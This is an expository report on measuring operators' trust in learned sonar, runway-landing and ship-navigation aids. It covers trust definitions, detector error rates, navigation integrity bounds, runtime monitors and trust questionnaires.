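# Measuring operator trust in machine-learning sensing and navigation systems

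## Operators, learned components and what trust means

An operator is the person who uses or supervises a system and can act on its output, check it or override it. Operator trust is that person's attitude towards the system when they depend on it, the outcome is uncertain and a mistake could do harm. Psychologists and engineers have studied this trust since the 1980s, at first with autopilots, alarms and process controllers that followed rules written by their designers. Many newer systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model, usually a neural network, to data. These components find objects in sonar and camera images, estimate a vehicle's position or propose a course. Operators who trust a poor component too much may let its errors through, and those who trust a good one too little lose its help. To detect either problem, researchers have to measure the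 operator's trust and how well the component performs separately, then compare them.

In *Trusted Partners*, a policy brief on human-machine teams in the US military, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found notably less research on trust in AI than on trust in conventional automation. It therefore matters for every result whether the system was learned, rule-based or only simulated for the experiment.

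### Three operators at work

Navies look for mines by carrying high-frequency sonar over the seabed on specialised ships or unmanned underwater vehicles. The images are sharp, but there are a great many of them, and it is still difficult to tell a mine from any other object of the same size. Automated target recognition software searches the images first and marks whatever looks like a mine. An analyst then decides what to do about each mark. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain that many of the marks are false alarms because missing a mine is so serious that designers set the software to mark doubtful objects as well. Navies do not publish their settings. The researchers' experiment used a simulated aid, and seventy people from a university community, none of them recruited as naval analysts, searched sonar images that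 contained artificial mines.

The pilot's case involves a learned system that has flown. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing aid for small aircraft that the Swiss company Daedalean demonstrated to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in Florida. A camera under the wing faces forward. One neural network finds runways in the image, and the pilot selects one on the cockpit display. A second network reduces a 128-by-128-pixel crop of the image to six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Conventional software combines these with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The pilot sees the outline drawn over the camera image, along with the deviation from the intended glide path.

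The system mostly worked, but between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway, and in the evening it failed to find a runway that the FAA's pilots could see. The technology remains experimental for airliners. Airbus' *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes the company's camera-based landing as still in the research phase and far from commercial certification.

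The officer of the watch leads a ship's bridge team and, according to *Towards advanced decision making support for shipping safety*, has total responsibility for safe navigation on the master's behalf. A collision-avoidance aid calculates how the ship could stay clear of other vessels and presents the result as a suggestion. Madsen et al. tested a deliberately sparse version with seven deck-officer students in a bridge simulator to find out whether the traffic situation alone would make the suggestion understandable. The aid showed a proposed route as a dotted red line on a second electronic chart, without giving reasons. Some collision-avoidance aids use fixed rules and others contain learned components, but their suggestions can look the same on the chart.

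### From an error to an outcome

In all three jobs the operator sees only part of what the component gets right or wrong, and how much depends heavily on the job. A pilot on a clear day can check the outline against the runway by looking out of the window. A mine analyst may never learn what lay in a patch of seabed that the software left unmarked. The watch officer sees the other ship pass at a safe distance, but not whether it would have done so without the turn. The operator forms an attitude to the system from such evidence, training and hearsay. This attitude influences whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the next output, and that choice affects the outcome.

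The operator uses what they see of that outcome as evidence in the next round, which is why *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of trust as a feedback cycle. An operator who switches a component off leaves the cycle and may never find out that the component has improved.

No step in this chain determines the next. The learned system was plainly wrong about the river in Florida, but the error had no consequences because the aircraft was not landing. Sensible use of an aid can also fail to improve the result. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, participants used the automatic cues in a way that matched the cues' quality reasonably well. But at the times of day when they were most alert, they detected and classified targets no better with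 the cues than without them.

Where a measure sits on the chain therefore matters. Engineers measure the first link by comparing a component's output with the known truth and counting the errors. Questionnaires collect operators' own reports of their beliefs and attitude. Counts of accepted alerts and overrides record action. Gaze shows which evidence the operator gathers before acting. Signals such as brain activity may partly reflect the attitude itself, though their interpretation is much less direct. Mathematical models estimate the attitude from whichever other measures are available.

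*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of these methods, compares them with a model of trust within organisations that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. Trust itself is only one of the model's six parts. The others lead to trust, surround it or result from it, such as a person's general propensity to trust or the risks that person then takes. According to the review, many questionnaires mainly measure how able or dependable the system seems, which comes before trust in the model, and researchers often report the result as "trust".

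### Trust, trustworthiness, dependence and safety

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the most widely used definition. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who knew for certain what the component would do, or who had nothing to lose, would not need to trust it. The need for vulnerability makes trust difficult to study in a laboratory. Participants in the mine-search experiment by Knocton and colleagues stood to lose a bonus of ten Canadian dollars, whereas an analyst at sea could lose a ship.

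Not all writers define trust as an attitude. Mayer and colleagues defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention, and some writers define it as the behaviour itself. Wisniewski et al. illustrate the difference between attitude and intention with a navigation system. The attitude is the expectation that the system will probably get the traveller to their destination on time, and the intention is the willingness to follow its route. They suggest calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" so that "trust" does not refer to both.

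Lee and See argue against defining trust as behaviour, even though an observer can see behaviour but not an attitude, because behaviour has too many other causes. They place trust in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to action, and other factors intervene along the way. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An overworked operator may leave a system in control despite doubting it. A researcher who defined trust as use would classify the hurried operator as distrustful and the overworked one as trusting.

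This report uses a separate word, dependence, for the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving the system in control. Trust influences dependence, but the link between them is often weak.

Trustworthiness belongs to the system. It consists of the properties that would justify trust, whatever the operator happens to believe. Lee and See sort the information that bears on it into performance, process and purpose. For a mine detector, performance is its record of hits and errors, process is how it tells mines from rocks and whether that method suits the seabed below, and purpose is what its designers built it to find. Reliability, how often the system is right under stated conditions, is the part of trustworthiness that is easiest to count. Konaev and colleagues quote an earlier defence report to the effect that "trust is not an innate trait of the system", and the remark is a useful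 check on talk of building trust into a machine. Engineers can build in trustworthiness, and the operator may or may not respond to it. (Navigation engineers have a term of their own, integrity, for how far the position information deserves trust, timely warnings included.)

Safety concerns the whole operation and its outcomes, so the safety of a flight depends on the pilot's attention as well as on whether the landing aid is trustworthy. A pilot who is watching the runway can land safely even with an untrustworthy aid. People who judge such systems seem to make a similar distinction. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* started with five dimensions of trust in autonomous collision avoidance and applied factor analysis, which groups answers that vary together. Four dimensions, including dependability and predictability, merged into one factor for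 the system's competence, while safety remained separate.

### Reliance, compliance, misuse and disuse

Many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" for every kind of dependence. Narrower terms help when a system gives alerts. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means taking no action when there is no alert. The simulated mine detector shows why the difference matters. Knocton and colleagues ran it at two settings, each for 100 images, of which 50 contained a mine. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their counts.

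| Setting | Mines marked | False alarms | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower false-alarm rate | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 39 of 45 (87%) | 44 of 55 (80%) |
| Higher false-alarm rate | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 45 of 57 (79%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

The aid was right on 83 of 100 images at both settings, but an analyst had better grounds for compliance at the lower setting and for reliance at the higher one. A single trust rating does not separate compliance from reliance.

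Compliance is harder to justify on real seabeds, because mines are rare there. If one image in a thousand contained a mine, fewer than one alert in 250 would be real at the error rates of the higher setting, and an analyst who began to ignore the alerts would be reacting to how rarely they were right. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper supplied much of the field's vocabulary, blame false alarms for much of what they call disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation. They observe that designers often trade false alarms against misses without considering how rare the target is. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

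Misuse is the opposite failure, in which people rely on automation more than they should and stop monitoring it properly. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its conventional automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Parasuraman and Riley add abuse, in which designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. Misuse and disuse describe what people do, while overtrust and undertrust describe an attitude that may explain it, namely trust above or below what the system's reliability justifies. An accident report can establish misuse fairly directly, but establishing overtrust requires some evidence of what the crew thought.

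### Where an operator's trust comes from

Two pilots can trust the same landing aid to very different degrees before either has seen it make a mistake. Hoff and Bashir (2015) accounted for such differences with three layers of trust, which Walker and colleagues have since explained and criticised. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, and it varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, such as low sun on the approach and a pilot's doubts about landing by hand. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from manuals, colleagues and the news, and the rest develops with experience.

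Walker and colleagues object that the line between situational and learned trust is unclear, because people learn about a system through specific situations. They add that researchers have used the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to separate the expectations a person brings to a system from calibration, the adjustment that comes from using it. This division is probably more useful for measurement, because a rating on the first day mostly reflects the operator and the system's reputation rather than the system itself.

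They also argue that experience should mean the number of different situations an operator has met, rather than hours or kilometres. They cite a road study by Beggiato and colleagues that suggests why. Fifteen drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, a conventional driver aid that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They forgot limitations that the manual had described but that never came up on the road.

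### What learning changes for the operator

A limitation that never comes up is a particular problem with learned components, because their errors tend to cluster in conditions unlike the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that a network could behave in any way at all on images from outside the intended range, and that no performance guarantee holds for them. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues gave the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians well in simulation but poorly when they behaved unexpectedly, for instance by walking beside a bicycle or crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

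A learned component can still work well in unfamiliar conditions, however. The Florida system performed well at one runway absent from its training data, even with the sun shining into the camera. At another such runway, it gave no guidance on two approaches when a parallel runway came into view first. Designers of conventional automation can often state its limits as rules, but the operator of a learned component has to guess when conditions no longer resemble the training data.

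The causes of an error are also hard to see. On one approach, the landing aid slightly underestimated the aircraft's distance and altitude because the database held a slightly wrong runway width. A wrong width does not change the outline on the screen, so a pilot who checked only that the outline fitted the runway would not have noticed the error. An error in the network cannot be traced to a written rule, because the network consists of millions of fitted numbers. A pilot who cannot tell a database error from a network error does not know whether to expect the error again at the next airport.

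Updates are another difficulty. The Florida network was fixed at design time and did not learn in flight, so repeated landings at a new runway would not have improved it. A pilot can learn how a fixed network behaves, but once the developer installs a retrained version, the learned trust built up over months is based on a component that is no longer in the aircraft. The new network may handle rivers correctly but do worse on something the old one managed, and only new tests will reveal where it has changed.

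An operator's trust is thus appropriate when it matches the system's reliability. Researchers call this match trust calibration, and it can be lost quickly. Judging it requires answering two questions. The first is whether a rating, a count of overrides or a pattern of gaze measures trust, or mostly measures workload, habit and a general liking for machines. The second is whether the operator's trust changes when a component becomes more or less reliable. The second question depends on the first, because trust that appears unaffected by a system's errors may only have been measured badly.

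## How the system's own reliability is measured

Judging whether an operator trusts a system too much or too little requires a measure of the system's reliability, and the best measure depends on the system. A mine detector gives yes-or-no answers, so engineers count its errors. A navigation system's position estimate is always slightly wrong, so engineers estimate how large the error could be and whether a warning would come in time. Camera-based landing aids need both approaches because a neural network first finds the runway, and conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position.

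### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose automated target recognition software searches 1,000 sonar images, 20 of which show a mine. It marks 18 of the mines and misses 2. It also marks 98 of the 980 images that contain no mine and leaves the other 882 unmarked.

| | Mine | No mine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| No alert | 2 misses | 882 correct rejections | 884 |
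| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of mines that the software marks, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of mine-free images that it marks, 98 of 980, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all images that it gets right, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are right, about 16%, although an analyst who learns that the software is 90% accurate might reasonably expect nine in ten to be right. Of the 884 images it leaves unmarked, 882 have no mine, or 99.8%.

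The alerts are poor because a tenth of 980 empty images is far more than nine tenths of 20 mines. If *p* is the share of images with a mine (the base rate), *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

If half of the images showed mines, the same software would produce 450 hits and 50 false alarms, and 90% of its alerts would be right, even though the software had not improved. This is a problem for anyone who trains operators or runs experiments on image sets with many targets, because trust that suits those sets will be far too high at sea.

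Accuracy is a particularly bad measure when targets are rare. Software that never gave an alert would be right on 980 of the 1,000 images, or 98%, but miss every mine.

In a learned detector, the balance between false alarms and misses usually depends on a threshold. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score and does not display objects that score below the threshold. If a higher threshold left 14 hits and 20 false alarms, accuracy would rise to 97.4% and 41% of the alerts would be right, but the software would miss six mines instead of two. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of missing a mine. A study that compares trust with "the reliability" of such a detector therefore has to specify which rate it uses, the threshold and the number of targets.

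Published figures for runway detectors depend on what counts as a hit and which images are used for testing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to draw a box around the runway and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. They counted a box as a hit only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. Most applications require 50%. The network found 78% of the runways (its recall), and 87% of its detections were correct (its precision). Each test image contained exactly one runway, so these figures do not measure how often the network would find a runway in a picture without one, such as a picture of the Florida river that misled the Daedalean system.

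An overall rate also hides differences between conditions. The network made an error on about 20% of the original images, 29% when the researchers added heavy artificial fog, and 82% when they added heavy image noise. An operator whose trust matched the average would trust the network far too much in poor conditions.

### Integrity in navigation

The US government's radionavigation plan officially defines integrity as "a measure of the trust" that users can place in the information, a definition repeated in *integrity*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But integrity is a property of the system, so it is part of the system's trustworthiness.

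Integrity concerns much rarer errors than accuracy does. According to *Integrity* (2011), an article in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's navigation encyclopedia, civil aviation usually states accuracy as the error that 95% of positions stay within. Integrity requirements concern percentages between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. Two receivers could therefore have the same accuracy even if one is occasionally wrong by a kilometre.

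Four terms are used to specify integrity. The alert limit is the largest error tolerable for a given operation. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error becoming intolerable and the warning. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit, and many definitions add the condition that no warning arrives in time. The protection level is an error bound that the system calculates as it runs, and the true error should exceed it no more often than the permitted integrity risk.

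The requirements depend on the operation. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites requirements for a mid-size car on a freeway. The car's sideways position should be accurate to 0.24 metres, with an alert limit of 0.72 metres and no more than one failure in 100 million hours. For services that protect pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the paper cites an alert limit of 0.4 metres and a time to alert of one second.

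The protection level is necessary because nobody in the car or aircraft can see the true position error. The system compares the protection level with the alert limit and reports itself as unavailable if the protection level is larger, even if the position is accurate.

### The Stanford diagram

Engineers check afterwards whether the protection levels covered the true errors. They record many positions in tests where a more accurate instrument measures the true position, then plot each one on a Stanford diagram, with the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. The diagonal separates errors that the protection level covered from those it did not, and two more lines mark the alert limit, one for each axis. The table gives an invented case for each region, with an alert limit of 40 metres.

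| True error | Protection level | Declared status | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 25 m | Available | Normal operation |
| 30 m | 25 m | Available | Misleading information |
| 50 m | 25 m | Available | Hazardously misleading information |
| 45 m | 60 m | Unavailable | Unavailable, and the bound holds |
| 70 m | 60 m | Unavailable | Unavailable, and the bound fails |

In the first three cases the operator sees the same status, "available", and the same protection level, 25 metres, yet in the third the position is dangerously wrong. In the fourth case the system rightly withdraws a bad position. An error of 10 metres with the same protection level would fall in the same region, and the operator would lose a good position. Engineers can always avoid misleading information by making protection levels very large, but the system would hardly ever be available.

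The diagram has no time axis, so Navipedia separates an integrity event, in which the error exceeds the protection level, from an integrity failure, in which this lasts longer than the time to alert without an alarm. Points just above the diagonal mark cases where the bound nearly failed.

### A learned landing system, step by step

Satellite navigation has used these methods for decades, and engineers have recently begun to apply them to neural networks. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a landing aid in which conventional software tests the network's output before anything else uses it.

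The network receives a 224-by-224-pixel crop of the camera image and estimates the positions of the runway's four corners. For each corner it produces a coarse grid of scores, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities. The estimate is the average of the grid positions, weighted by those probabilities, so it can fall between pixels. The researchers trained three versions on a public set of runway images, and their mean errors on the validation images were between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels.

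The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate as a measure of its uncertainty. The training images have no labels for the correct uncertainty, so the network is trained with a penalty that is lowest when the standard deviation is about as large as the actual error. For one coordinate with error *e* and standard deviation *s*, the standard form of this penalty is *e*²/(2*s*²) + ln *s*. If the error is 2 pixels, the penalty is 7.3 for a standard deviation of half a pixel, 1.2 for 2 pixels and 2.3 for 10 pixels. Over thousands of images, the network learns which kinds of image go with large errors.

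Engineers call such uncertainties calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, 95% ranges should contain the true corner 95% of the time. This is separate from trust calibration, which concerns the operator. Valentin and colleagues found that the stated uncertainties were slightly too small in the version they examined most closely, and estimated that increasing them by about 20% would correct this on the validation images.

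A solver then computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). Using the surveyed coordinates of the real corners, it searches for the pose from which a camera would see them as close as possible to where the network placed them. It gives less weight to corners with a large estimated uncertainty.

The consistency test comes from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which satellite navigation receivers use surplus satellites to detect a faulty signal. Four corners supply eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates as a check. If the corners are about as accurate as the network estimates, some pose will nearly fit all of them. The software divides each remaining misfit by its estimated uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. With sound measurements, this total averages 2. If designers accept one false alarm in 100,000 images,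 they set the limit at about 23 and treat any higher total as a fault.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. A runway of the known length cannot look like that from any position, so even the best-fitting pose left a large misfit and the test rejected the whole set of corners. The researchers then applied the same 184-metre displacement to all the validation images, and the total misfits were clearly separate from those of the unaltered predictions. This was a fairly easy test, since every fault was large and of the same kind.

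The test also cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. Valentin and colleagues point out that if the errors at all the corners are perfectly correlated, the wrong corners can fit a wrong pose exactly. For instance, if the network accurately outlined a parallel runway of the same size instead of the correct one, its output would pass the test, and the solver would place the aircraft well to one side of its true position.

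So a position that passes the test still needs a bound on its error. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived a bound for this design by adding two parts. The first covers ordinary noise. It is the standard deviation of the position, calculated from the stated pixel uncertainties and multiplied by about 4.6 under the researchers' settings. The second covers a fault that the test has missed. The researchers assume that one corner is wrong, in the direction that shifts the computed position most relative to the misfit it adds. They then calculate how large that error could be and still have a realistic chance of passing the test, repeat this for each corner and keep the worst result.

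A risk budget determines how often the test may miss a fault. The researchers allowed a total integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 and assigned half of it, 5 in a million, to missed faults. They assumed that any one corner is faulty in 1 of every 10,000 images, so about 4 images in 10,000 have a faulty corner. The test may therefore miss no more than about 1 in 80 of these faults.

Bruvik and colleagues calculated the bounds in simulation only, for a runway 3 kilometres long and pixel errors of about one pixel:

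| Distance from runway | What the system uses | Bound along the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | Four corners | over 700 m |
| 2 km | Four corners, with orientation from another instrument | under 140 m |
| 1 km | Four points | over 400 m |
| 1 km | 30 points | under 26 m |

The bounds were much tighter in the other directions. At 2 kilometres with four corners, the sideways and vertical bounds were between 24 and 52 metres, and knowing the orientation reduced them to about 2.5 and 6 metres. Distance is harder to estimate because the camera views the runway nearly head-on, so moving forward and tilting the nose shift the corners in almost the same way.

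A bound of 700 metres means that the software cannot rule out an error that large at the required probability, though the actual error may be smaller. With any alert limit below 700 metres, the software would have to declare itself unavailable. Four corners are enough for a precise estimate on most images, but they seem to be too few to show that a particular estimate is safe.

The weakest input is the assumed fault rate. For satellites, engineers can use historical monitoring data, but Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable record exists for corners found by a neural network. The result is sensitive to this rate. If each corner were faulty once in 1,000 images, and the faults were independent, two corners would be wrong at once in about 6 images per million. That alone would use up more than half of the total risk budget, and with only four corners the method cannot check for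 double faults.

### When conditions differ from the training data

Every step after the network depends on the uncertainties it outputs. The solver weights the corners by them, the consistency test divides by them, and the protection level is proportional to them. If the network predicted half the true uncertainty in an unfamiliar scene, the protection level would be half as large as it should be. The consistency test would catch some of these cases, because corners with unexpectedly large errors usually fit badly, but it would still pass errors that happened to agree with each other.

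The stated uncertainty can fail in this way because the network learns it from data. In training, the network can learn that distant or blurred corners tend to have larger errors. It has no examples of its errors in weather that the training images did not include, but it still outputs an uncertainty value. Statisticians distinguish ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) from uncertainty about whether the model is adequate (epistemic uncertainty). A network that fits its uncertainties to past errors captures epistemic uncertainty poorly, especially far from its training data.

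In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, an Airbus-led study, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) took a trained runway network and added a component that estimates the uncertainty of each corner without changing the network's predictions. On familiar landing images, the estimated uncertainties matched the actual errors well. On a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, which was unlike the training data, the network failed in several frames, and the estimated uncertainties did not consistently reveal the failures. One approach cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that designers cannot count on the uncertainty to rise when the network fails.

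Even on familiar images, the uncertainty of the aircraft's position was less well calibrated than that of the corners. Klushyn and colleagues suggest two reasons. The calculation that converts pixels into metres uses a straight-line approximation, which becomes inaccurate when the runway is far away and covers few pixels. It also treats the camera's mounting and lens properties as exactly known. Well-calibrated uncertainty for the network's output therefore does not guarantee well-calibrated uncertainty for the aircraft's position, which is what the pilot cares about.

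An overconfident component can also make the combined position less accurate, even when the other instruments are working well. Navigation software usually gives more weight to sources with lower stated uncertainty. Suppose satellite navigation has a standard deviation of 3 metres and the camera system's stated value is 1 metre. The camera then receives 90% of the weight, and if fog has made its position wrong by 50 metres, the combined position is wrong by about 45 metres.

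One remedy is to add separate monitors that detect when not to use the network. Dario and colleagues tried three on their runway detector. The first checked whether the aircraft was inside the approach region they had designed the network for. The second compared simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, with those of the training images. The third checked the network's internal values for patterns unlike those that accompany correct detections.

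Together the monitors rejected 48% of the images on which the network was wrong, but they also rejected many on which it was right, which made up 31% of the whole set. This was only slightly better than random rejection. The monitors rejected about 41% of all the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Whether an image fell inside the approach region was an especially weak predictor of error. The network's error rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 22% outside the region and 20% inside it.

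The results on degraded images were more mixed. With heavy noise, the monitor of image properties rejected every image, which removed all the errors along with the remaining correct detections. In heavy fog it caught nearly all the errors but rejected about 95% of the images, most of which the network had right. With a medium level of frosted blur it caught only about one error in six. The monitor of internal values did worst with heavy noise, where it would have been most useful because the network was wrong on 82% of the images. It caught about one in 17 of those errors. This monitor probably has the same weakness as the stated uncertainties, since the noise disturbs the internal values it relies on.

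### Integrity and credibility

A protection level can be calculated correctly from wrong assumptions. In *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) propose separating integrity from credibility. In their terms, integrity concerns whether the risk of using dangerously wrong information without a warning is small enough for a particular operation. Credibility concerns whether the evidence and the model justify the stated uncertainty or risk.

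Three hypothetical cases illustrate the difference between a system's accuracy and the credibility of its stated uncertainty. In the first, the position error grows, but the system increases its stated uncertainty and warns the user in time. Accuracy is poor, but the report is credible and nobody uses the bad position. In the second, the error is currently small, but the stated uncertainty is too small because the calculation ignores that two sensors tend to go wrong together. Separate validation data can reveal this before any harm occurs. In the third, a dangerous error persists without a warning. The cause may be a false assumption, or this may be one of the very rare failures that a sound calculation had allowed for. A single event is not enough to tell which.

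The distinction applies to the landing systems. Results in fog at Charlotte contradicted a claim about uncertainty, but the fog did not cause a dangerous landing. The bounds from Bruvik and colleagues meet a stated risk requirement on paper, but their credibility depends on a fault rate that nobody has measured. The claimed reliability might be wrong, so an operator whose trust matched it could still be overtrusting the system.

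### What the operator sees

Very little of this analysis has to reach the operator. A mine analyst sees the marks that passed the threshold, and the pilot in Florida saw an outline and a deviation from the glide path. In the scheme Bruvik and colleagues describe, the calculation determines whether the system is available, and if it is not, the crew can turn to other instruments. A pilot who saw only that status could not tell whether the protection level was far below the alert limit or just below it.

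Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, propose a somewhat more detailed message for vehicles in road tunnels, where satellite signals disappear. The status would be "nominal" when the bound is within the alert limit and all checks pass; "degraded" when the bound is too large or the sensors can observe too little; and "fallback" when the bound, the timing or the identity of the vehicle is invalid. They insist that a calculated bound is only a candidate for a protection level until tests have shown how often it holds. The vehicle would use the message to widen its safety margins or enter a minimum-risk mode, so a driver might notice only the change in behaviour.

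A pilot has no direct sign that an error has exceeded the protection level, just as an analyst may never hear of a missed mine, but the pilot notices each time the navigation system becomes unavailable. Hazardously misleading information is also so rare by design that most operators will never encounter it. Operators therefore learn from experience mainly how often the system is too cautious.

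## Questionnaires and single ratings

Error counts and protection levels describe only the system, so researchers usually measure an operator's trust by asking about it. The shortest method is a single question, such as how much a mine analyst trusts the detection software on a scale from 1 to 7. Answering takes seconds, but one analyst may take "trust" to mean that the software is accurate and another that it feels comfortable to use. A questionnaire reduces this problem by using several statements, called items, so that the result does not depend on a single wording.

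### Building and scoring a questionnaire

To build a trust questionnaire, researchers usually start with a definition of trust and collect many candidate items from theories, older questionnaires and experts. A large group of people answers all the items about a system. Factor analysis then sorts the items into groups, called factors. An item's loading indicates how strongly it is related to its factor. The researchers drop items with weak loadings and, ideally, use confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the same grouping fits answers from new people.

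Participants rate each item, usually on five or seven points, and the researcher averages the ratings within each factor. Agreement with an unfavourable item, such as "I am wary of the system", implies less trust, so the researcher may reverse that rating before averaging, which turns a 2 into a 6 on a seven-point scale.

Items that measure the same thing should produce similar answers. The usual index of this consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

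alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) recommend a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7 for a new scale and above 0.8 for an established one. An alpha above about 0.95 probably means that the items repeat each other. They also point out that alpha rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.4 between items, four items give an alpha of 0.73 and twelve give 0.89, although the answers to the twelve agree no more closely.

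A high alpha also does not show what the items measure. Answers to a dozen statements about how pleasant the display looks would probably correlate with each other too. Evidence that a questionnaire measures trust has to come from elsewhere, such as scores that fall when researchers make the system worse.

### Muir's items

In 1987, Muir published the earliest scale for trust in machines. Its main ideas came from research on couples by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who had argued that trust in a partner starts with predictability, progresses to dependability and ends in faith. After using a system, operators answer nine questions about how predictable and dependable it is and how much faith they have that it will cope in future. They also rate their trust in the whole system and in particular parts of it. Muir and Moray later extended Muir's three components to six, which they added together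 to model overall trust.

The early experiments used conventional automation in a simulated process plant, with only six to twelve participants each. A later six-item version reached alphas between 0.87 and 0.91, but researchers have rarely tested the scale in other ways. Razin and Feigh conclude that it mainly measures how capable the machine seems, and they no longer recommend it. Perceived capability may still be the right thing to measure in a study of whether operators notice a component's errors.

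### The 12-item scale of Jian and colleagues

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) objected that existing questionnaires depended on each researcher's own theory of trust. In work for the US Air Force, they instead started from the words people associate with trust. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped select 96 words. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, thinking of either people, automated systems or trust in general. In a third study, participants compared pairs of words for similarity, and a cluster analysis sorted the words into 12 groups, each of which became one item on the scale.

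The version published in 2000 is now the most widely used trust questionnaire in the field. Participants rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five items are unfavourable, for example that the system is deceptive or behaves in an underhanded way. The other seven include "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". Some of the wording is odd when applied to a machine. Razin and Feigh trace this to the clusters, which they believe came from the ratings of trust between people rather than of trust in machines. The selection also dropped "competence" and "predictability", which seem fairly important for evaluating a runway detector.

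Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, so that one average over all 12 items would be enough. They relied on a correlation of about −0.95 between words' trust ratings and their distrust ratings. A different group of students supplied each set. The correlation shows that words close in meaning to "trust" are far in meaning from "distrust". But nobody in these studies had used a system, and an operator could still feel some trust and some distrust towards the same one.

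Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 US residents who had each just watched two staged videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In each pair, one system worked well and the other failed badly. The table gives the average scores.

| Video | Trust (7 items) | Distrust (5 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
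| Chatbot gives absurd answers, such as that the sky is brown | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely through a city | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems not to slow down for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The single-factor model fitted the answers poorly. One index of misfit, which should stay below 0.06, was 0.157. With separate factors for trust and distrust, it fell to 0.103. That is still too high, but two other indices now met the usual standards. Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, and the two scores correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust and never to combine all 12 items. Spain and colleagues had already found the same two factors for conventional automation.

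The scale clearly separates a good system from a hopeless one. But the videos showed such extreme cases that they provide little evidence on whether scores would change if a mine detector's hit rate fell from 90% to 80%. The viewers also had nothing at stake, whereas the usual definition of trust requires vulnerability.

### Körber's questionnaire

Körber's 2018 questionnaire separates trust from the reasons for it. *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, an entry in the online HRI Scale Database of scales for robot research, lists its 19 items. Two concern trust directly, including "I trust the system". Others cover the system's competence, how understandable and predictable it is, the developers' intentions ("The developers take my well-being seriously"), the user's familiarity with similar systems and their general attitude to automation. Five items are worded unfavourably, so researchers reverse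 their scores before averaging each group.

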